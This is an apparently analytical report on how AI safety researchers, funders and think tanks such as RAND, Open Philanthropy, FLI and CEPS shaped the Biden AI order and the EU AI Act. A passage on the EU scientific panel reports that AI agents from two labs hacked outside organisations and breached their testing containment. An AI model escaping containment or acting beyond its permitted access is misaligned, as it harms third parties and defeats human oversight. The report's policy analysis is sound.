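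Bordelon also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated the figure. Cruz later said the amount was $16 million, for work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz called an attempt to minimise its role. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that Hiday described RAND's job as doing research and then sharing it. An AI researcher whom Politico did not name said RAND had recommended key provisions first, instead of helping officials draft their own priorities. Liberty Nation quotes the researcher as saying that RAND had thereby gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an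 "influence operation".

The evidence that RAND influenced the order is strong by the standards of this field. Matheny had a reason to impress his staff, but he was speaking privately, and RAND confirmed at least part of the story after it had become embarrassing. It is less clear how much of the final wording came from RAND, because neither the White House nor RAND has published the drafts.

Cruz also writes that the order contains all six recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before the signing (Alstott, 2023, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Cruz cites both documents but does not compare them line by line. Even a close match could mean that Alstott was recommending in public what he already knew the White House was drafting.

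If the reporting duty was RAND's idea, it was adopted and later reversed, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whether the donors bought influence

Critics argue that donors buy influence over policy and, separately, that the donors' view of risk pushes out everyone else's.

Nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to put in the order, though the sequence looks bad, because a foundation paid for work on AI risk and the recipient then helped write a rule about AI risk. Matheny and Alstott also had a more direct route into government than the grant. According to VentureBeat, they had earlier worked together in the Biden administration, on the National Security Council and in the White House's science office. Former colleagues would probably have taken their calls without the grant. The money more likely affected how much work they could offer,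 by paying for researchers' time. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so $15 million was a small part of its income but could fund a lot of work in a new field.

A donor can have influence without giving instructions, by picking people who already agree with it and helping them get into positions where their views count. Open Philanthropy disclosed some of this in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), which announced $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion and praised his earlier work, including in the White House. He put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund.

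RAND's defenders can point to the policy Matheny (2023) described in Senate testimony, which requires RAND to disclose conflicts of interest and name the funders of its published research. In the same passage, Matheny specified that the testimony "is not a research publication". Private drafts for the White House are not research publications either. Anyone could learn from Open Philanthropy's website that it funded RAND, but the public learned about the drafting from a journalist.

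Horizon's case is weaker evidence of influence. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Many effective altruists favour chip export controls, but so do many Republicans who worry about China, and Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow. Congress left the bill out of that year's final defence act.

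Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, considers the arrangement a conflict of interest regardless of what any fellow did. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host direct the fellow's work. Some of its fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Stretton's objection still has some force, because an office with a free specialist on one subject will probably do more work on that subject, even if the fellow is neutral.

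The second charge, that one view of risk crowds out others, does not fit the executive order very well. Outside Section 4, the order had sections on workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. TechCongress's 2026 fellows also work on privacy, antitrust and automation. Crowding out is more plausible inside a single office. No member of the House appears to employ anyone who works only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...*). In such an office, a fellow may be the only person who can judge whether a proposal makes sense.

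Defenders of philanthropic placements also point out that industry pays for people in government. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This makes it odd to single out philanthropists, who do not usually sell the product that Congress might regulate, though they can still have a financial interest in it. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

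The same article shows how hard it can be to tell who paid for an official. Matheny, then in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and supplied nearly all its funding. But the records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so taxpayers paid for his White House work.

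Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on chip exports to China, and the Examiner stresses that Anthropic later wrote to the Trump administration urging it to keep them. That letter came in 2025, well after the policy began, so it is evidence that Anthropic agreed with Buchanan, not that it influenced him. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

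### A link to a funder becomes a liability

By early 2024, opponents could use these connections against a person even if they did not dispute his technical qualifications. In March, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited two anonymous sources who claimed that staff at the standards agency NIST were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. The staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity.

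Christiano had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements. He had also started the testing project that became part of METR, as the Commerce Department noted in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*. The department appointed him anyway. Ars Technica found no public statements from NIST staff who might be considering leaving. The department does not comment on staffing, so some may have left quietly.

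In September 2024, Cruz widened the attack from one person to a network in a letter to RAND. He demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, and linked RAND to Open Philanthropy, Horizon, Anthropic and what he called the administration's "censorship" of social media. Parts of the letter are wrong or out of date. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company owns or runs it. He said Matheny was still on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023. He also wrote that the order covered every company "even considering developing" an AI model, but its compute threshold excluded nearly all of them. Other connections were real, including Matheny's seat on Horizon's board.

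After Biden left office, Fox News revived the story of the order in an article about Matheny's links to effective altruism. RAND told Fox that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule out his colleagues having written drafts. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to public criticism from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, by listing points on which the company agreed with the administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). The following month Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

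In 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, seems to have lost a government job because of his ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department chose him to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, but replaced him during onboarding with Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the change to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Fall resigned after three months.

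Less prominent placements have continued to grow. Horizon has its largest cohort so far, and in the summer of 2026 it opened a rapid-response fellowship to place AI security specialists in executive branch offices as soon as possible, according to Opportunity Desk. Horizon alumni have found jobs at the State Department and the Pentagon. Agencies short of technical staff are apparently less concerned about who trained a junior adviser than the White House is about who runs a testing centre.

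Congress may also start to pay for more of this expertise itself. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, is recruiting an AI fellow directly for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin reports that others are expected to do the same. Most technical knowledge in Congress still comes from committee staff. The majority party hires most of them, so when the majority changes, so does the party choosing most of these experts.

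## Expert panels and commissioned studies

Governments also ask for advice by appointing a panel or paying for a study. A research group that takes part does not have to persuade officials that the subject matters, because they have already chosen the question. Officials usually choose the experts too, and they rarely have to explain how they used the advice. A few standing bodies have more freedom. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, can take up a subject on its own initiative, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's November 2026 advice, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

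### The High-Level Expert Group

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write a set of ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM. With trade associations included, industry had 26 seats, or half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. The seat count may understate industry's presence, because *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, a journalistic investigation, found ties between large technology companies and members from outside business.

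The philosopher Thomas Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons research, the scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition of individuals, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed to have the term removed from the whole document. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, refer to "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

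This account comes from people who lost the argument, but Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, told much the same story. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, as the person who got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a breakthrough and praised the group's diversity. In March, before the guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) showed slides at the European Parliament that described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated". In an article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he still thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

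Academics, as well as industry, pressed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. According to Klöver and Fanta, two other academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. Only a footnote survived, recording that many members considered such risks unrealistic. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines, wrote that none of their work reached the final version.

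The group's second document, in June 2019, contained 33 recommendations. One was to ban AI-based scoring of people, which had lost its label as a red line in April. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) criticized much of the rest for being vague or only recommending further study. The Commission did not have to follow the recommendations. After its White Paper on AI appeared in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

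Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in 2019 by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it stated in the explanatory memorandum that the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, derived from the guidelines. The final Act contains binding duties on data governance (Article 10), transparency (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy and robustness (Article 15). Two other requirements were weakened. Developers must examine their data for bias, but no article requires fair results, and environmental well-being appears mainly in Article 95, on voluntary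 codes of conduct. Recital 27, which is not binding, lists all seven requirements and credits the expert group.

Some of the red lines that the panel deleted also became law. Article 5 bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Article 50 requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act does not cover military systems, so the line on autonomous weapons counts as ignored. Many campaigners and members of Parliament wanted the same bans, so it is hard to say how much any of these rules owe to Metzinger's workshops.

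### The CEPS cost study

The Commission also needed to estimate what the AI Act would cost. In late 2020 the think tank CEPS, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, wrote a study to support the impact assessment. One of its estimates was that compliance would add about 17% to the cost of an AI system.

A year later the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, used that figure as the basis for a much larger one. It said the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and €10.9 billion a year by 2025 (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). It also said the Act could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

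The researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the centre had probably reached €31 billion by taking 17% of an upper estimate of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total (the Commission expected 5–15%). Correcting for this alone would cut the figure to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements, and most companies would at least have been checking that their systems were accurate.

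The €400,000 figure had a similar origin. The Act requires a quality management system, a set of internal procedures, for high-risk products. CEPS had estimated that a new system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus a year's maintenance comes to €401,400. A company that already had such a system would pay much less.

Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the centre's report, defended his number in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He said he had included quality management, while Commission staff said they had left it out because most companies making AI systems already had it. He also argued that the dispute came down to the share of systems that would count as high-risk. It is fair to question that share, and CEPS conceded that researchers could challenge its 10% figure. But the centre itself claimed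 that a little over a third of the economy fell into high-risk sectors, and a third of €31 billion is only about €10 billion. CEPS also pointed out that the proposal did not classify whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets in.

The claim seems to have kept circulating after it was corrected. News outlets had already run headlines about a cost of $36 billion, and *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a later article in The Parliament Magazine, still used the old total. Tech Monitor quoted a Commission official who rightly replied that the centre had confused the impact assessment with a support study, but the article wrongly attributed that study to the European Investment Bank.

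### Outside specialists for the AI Office

Once the AI Act was in force, the Commission had to decide which models the Act's rules on general-purpose AI covered. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. That October it published six of their studies in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One of them, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), deals with measuring and verifying training compute. Jaime Sevilla, who heads Epoch AI, and two of the centre's own staff helped write it.

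Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, worked on *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models*. Under the Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models, but the Act does not explain how to measure them. The study proposes testing models on a varied set of existing benchmarks and applying principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few numbers. Officials could then compare models on one general measure of capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since a biased model does more harm if millions rely on it.

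These researchers were answering a question that officials had to settle within months, which is close to the conditions Carol Weiss set for direct use of research. The Joint Research Centre confirms that the work informed the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, but does not say which parts. One of the six studies proposes using changes in behaviour to judge whether a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission seems to have chosen a different method. Its July 2025 guidelines mainly use compute, as the consultation draft did, perhaps because companies can count it more easily. The public could not compare the two methods during the consultation that spring because the studies came out three months after the guidelines.

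The European Commission has continued to publish research on how to apply its own rules. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one commitment in the code, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for providers.

The AI Office also pays outsiders to help it test models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In 2025 the office prepared a tender worth €9,080,000 (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). Five of the tender's six lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks.

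FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and its subcontractors include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Over three years they will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how an attacker might use a model, set risk thresholds, build tests and try them on frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The lot on sociotechnical risks went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the office prepare the Code of Practice.

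A contract like this may give a research group more influence than a clause in the Act would. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it sets no limit on how much help a model can give with a weapon. The contractors will propose one. The AI Office can reject their proposal, but it has so few evaluators of its own that it will probably rely heavily on the work it has paid for.

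### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act also gives the AI Office a permanent source of advice, the Scientific Panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The European Commission chooses up to 60 experts through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. The panel recommends its chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission then appoints.

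Members may not be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Risto Uuk, 2026) describes them as "barred from ties to AI providers", which slightly overstates the rule. The ban applies to the experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and contains no reference to their employers, so a researcher whose organisation tests models for a developer could qualify. Members must declare any interest that someone might reasonably think compromises them, and the Commission must publish the declarations.

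The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, which it can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has 60 members, and at least 31 must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the provider, evaluate the model or require changes. Otherwise, it closes the alert. The AI Office therefore has to respond, which the High-Level Expert Group could not expect, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons.

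The panel cannot investigate by itself. If a member working on a task needs a company's documents, a third of the panel must agree to the request, and the AI Office can still refuse, though it must explain why. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime, according to MLex's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it opened the call for experts only in June 2025 and did not appoint them until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year.

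AI safety researchers are well represented among the 60 names the European Commission has published. They include Hobbhahn, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long studied catastrophic risk at Cambridge. The AI Office takes advice from Gleave and also pays FAR.AI. The independence rule does not cover this conflict because FAR.AI is not a provider. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, has to manage such conflicts.

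The panel's first known contribution to enforcement came in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, a risk that the 2019 expert group had reduced to a footnote. It then supplied questions for the AI Office to use in its requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Commission has not identified which questions came from the panel,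 and it had reported no qualified alert by 25 November.

### State committees in the United States

Many American states have set up AI committees to advise their legislators or governors. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran up to 64 web searches per state and found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published at least one report. They then compared these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. For each of its 24 risk categories, they compared the share of state reports that mentioned the risk with the share of research documents that did.

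The two groups agreed on some subjects. Misinformation came up in 44% of the state reports and 46% of the research documents. The differences were largest for the risks that concern AI safety researchers most:

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
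| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons in the state reports. That must be an error, since no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%, while three out of 18 is just over 16%.

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The research documents were written to classify risks, so they naturally mention more of them, whereas a state report may run to five pages and deal mostly with government chatbots. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the state reports mentioned two of the risks more often than the research documents did. One researcher did most of the matching, and a passing mention counted as much as a chapter. The significance threshold was also lenient for so many categories,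 so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, though the gap between 48% and zero is too big for that. The paper also misattributes quotations to Alaska, which it lists as having no committee. They seem to come from Arkansas.

The committees also heard more from industry than from any other group. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Many of the recommendations would have given drafters little guidance on what to write into law. Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law but didn't specify which laws, and Connecticut's wanted a permanent advisory committee.

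California and Illinois, both in the sample, later passed laws on frontier models. Their committees' 2023 and 2024 reports did not mention AI systems that pursue their own goals, so the legislators who took up that risk probably learned of it elsewhere.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, but under the project's terms they summarise the evidence and do not recommend policies. Legislators can therefore use the report to support a proposal, but it contains no proposals for them to adopt or ignore.

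In July 2025 the staff of a California Assembly committee quoted the report in their analysis of SB 53, the state's bill on frontier models (California Assembly, 2025). They noted critics' argument that the evidence was still too thin to justify regulation, then quoted a passage on the same dilemma. According to the passage, early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly.

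The passage favours neither side, and an opponent of the bill could have quoted its first half. In the analysis, it let legislators treat thin evidence as a normal condition for deciding rather than a reason to delay. The quotation confirms that the report reached the committee's staff, but none of the bill's wording came from it. The findings in the law itself, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), cite a different expert report, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

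## General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants counted as high-risk, unlike a spam filter, so its provider had to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and other matters. A system's category depended on the "intended purpose" its provider gave. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released the year before, had no single purpose, and companies were already building it into many different products. The proposal contained no specific duties for a developer that sold such a model and let customers decide how to use it.

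### The first warnings

The Commission received more than 300 responses when it asked for comments on the proposal, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*. At least two described this gap in August 2021. *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) gave the example of a company that adapts a general language model for decisions in law or healthcare. It was unclear whether that company or the model's developer would have to meet the requirements. The researchers, from universities in Cambridge and Valencia, urged the Commission to deal with such systems "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

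Their request was vague, however. They asked the Commission to "consider how" to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems. For some other points, such as robustness, they supplied wording that officials could have copied into the Act.

The other warning came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which gives research grants but also campaigns, for example against autonomous weapons, so it falls between a research group and an advocacy group. Brakel (2021), in *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, predicted systems "even more generalised than GPT-3" and wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, gave an example of why this was needed. The proposed Act would regulate an AI system when it assessed students, but not when the same system recommended biased teaching materials. Assessing all uses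 was one of FLI's ten recommendations, which did not yet include a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI.

### The Council changes its mind

The first response from governments was a proposal to narrow the Act's coverage of general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, circulated a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, under which selling a general-purpose system would not in itself "trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act. A company that gave the system a high-risk purpose would become its provider and take on those obligations. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), the presidency's reason was that the original developer might have little influence over whether the final product complied.

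Uuk, who heads FLI's European policy work and helped shape these rules, calls the Slovenian text the first hint that the Act's structure had a gap. That is fair but incomplete, because the text wrote the gap into the draft Act instead of closing it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) continued to press the issue in March 2022 with *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which put general-purpose systems first among its ten topics. In May, FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) supplied draft articles. Under these, developers would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. Before release, a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to check products) would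 take part in the assessment.

FLI is best known for its work on catastrophic risk, but here it cited research that had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, and a report that a chatbot built on the model had told someone to commit suicide. It took its main economic argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. The argument was that if the Act exempted developers, small European companies that adapted American models would bear the whole cost of compliance and might be unable to comply. This was a good argument to put to the Council because several governments had already complained about the burden on small businesses.

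On 13 May 2022 the French presidency deleted the Slovenian article. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) applied many of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and documentation, to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. Developers would assess their own compliance, and small and medium-sized ones were exempt. A developer could also avoid these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

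The French text resembles FLI's draft, down to the article numbers (4a to 4c) and a list of functions such as speech recognition and translation, but this is poor evidence that the French copied FLI. FLI's paper mentions that the presidency was already considering moving the article to 4a, and the list of functions comes from the Slovenian text. The French did not use FLI's own wording. FLI defined general-purpose systems by what they can do, including purposes nobody intended, while the French text refers to what the provider intends. FLI also had allies, including Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who had already suggested a version of its definition in a draft opinion.

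Technology companies objected to the French text. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, traces the negotiations from June 2022 using drafts, lobbying papers and meeting records. Google told the Commission that it could accept documentation duties, but that requirements like human oversight were impractical for a model's developer. In November, 23 companies and research institutions, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to delete the separate chapter. The US government also objected in an informal paper. By contrast, Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) argued that developers and the companies that adapt their systems should share responsibility.

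The Czech presidency's text kept the principle that the requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide how, through later implementing acts, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported. Governments adopted this text as their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text dates from 25 November, so ChatGPT cannot be the reason the Council's position covered general-purpose AI.

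### Parliament after ChatGPT

ChatGPT had a much greater effect on Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. In December 2022, according to Wang, Parliament's lead negotiators had left general-purpose AI out of the high-risk categories and planned to deal with it separately. By January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). In February the negotiators proposed treating systems that generate text without human oversight as high-risk.

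In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act. Its lead authors included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. They argued that developers make the important choices about data and design, so companies further down the supply chain cannot repair all the resulting harms. The Council's text still allowed developers to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, and the signatories wanted to prevent this.

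AI Now and FLI agreed the Act should cover developers, but they worried about different things. AI Now's brief addressed harms that models were already causing and argued that the rules should cover a broad range of systems, not only chatbots and large language models. Researchers who studied catastrophic risk were more interested in the few most capable models and in tests that might reveal dangerous abilities. AI Now distrusted such tests and warned that narrow evaluation methods could turn regulation into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

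Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 added an Article 28b on "foundation models", including open-source ones. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and check their training data for bias. As AI Now had asked, Parliament also removed the exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses.

Article 28b also required appropriate levels of "interpretability" and "corrigibility". Corrigibility, meaning how readily people can correct a system or shut it down, is a technical term in AI safety research and very unusual in legislation. Its use here is better evidence that this research reached the drafters than anything in the French text, though it does not show who suggested the word.

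Companies had lobbied hard against such rules that spring. On 24 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back two days later. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Reuters he did not expect the law to become weaker in the short term.

### November 2023

It became weaker within six months, after two European start-ups had joined the opposition. Mistral AI's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O had said, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In Germany, Aleph Alpha argued in papers to the government that the law should regulate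 applications of AI, not models, which would have restored the approach of the Commission's original proposal.

In October the Spanish presidency proposed stricter duties for the most capable foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected at a working-party meeting on 9 November, and about ten days later they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, with no binding rules for the models themselves. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how self-regulation could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. He also pointed out that the plan would move compliance costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. ALLAI and FLI had made a similar argument the year before.

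On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that people would regard the Act as "a historic failure" if it no longer covered foundation models. The letter came too late to influence the next draft, a compromise that the Spanish presidency circulated to the other governments the same day. At most, it may have made the German government less willing to hold out in the final talks.

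The Spanish presidency's text, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), rejected the three countries' main demand by putting duties for models into the law, with extra ones for models that posed systemic risks. But the presidency described the duties as "very limited", and companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice. A footnote proposing a recital on model cards shows the three countries' influence.

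Parliament's negotiators risked losing the whole Act if they didn't reach a deal soon. Spain's presidency of the Council ended in December 2023, and Belgium, which was next, would have had only a few weeks to finish the law before Parliament broke up for the elections of June 2024. The negotiators reached a deal with the governments on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks.

### What became of the duties

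Lawmakers adopted the basic recommendation, and the final Act covers general-purpose models regardless of their use. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table below compares five duties with researchers' earlier requests. The request for an incident database comes from Clarke and colleagues' 2021 submission, and the others from FLI's draft articles of May 2022.

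| Duty | Researchers' request | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency, 28 November 2023 | Final Act | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose systems, including for misuse | All foundation models | All general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models only, with adversarial testing | Diluted |
| Documentation | All general-purpose systems | All foundation models | All general-purpose models | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Adopted |
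| Incident reports | A European database of safety incidents | No specific duty | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models, but no database | Diluted |
| Cybersecurity | All general-purpose systems | All foundation models | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models | Diluted |
| Outside testing | A notified body takes part before release | Independent experts suggested as one method | No duty | No duty to use outsiders, but developers must describe any external adversarial tests | Diluted |

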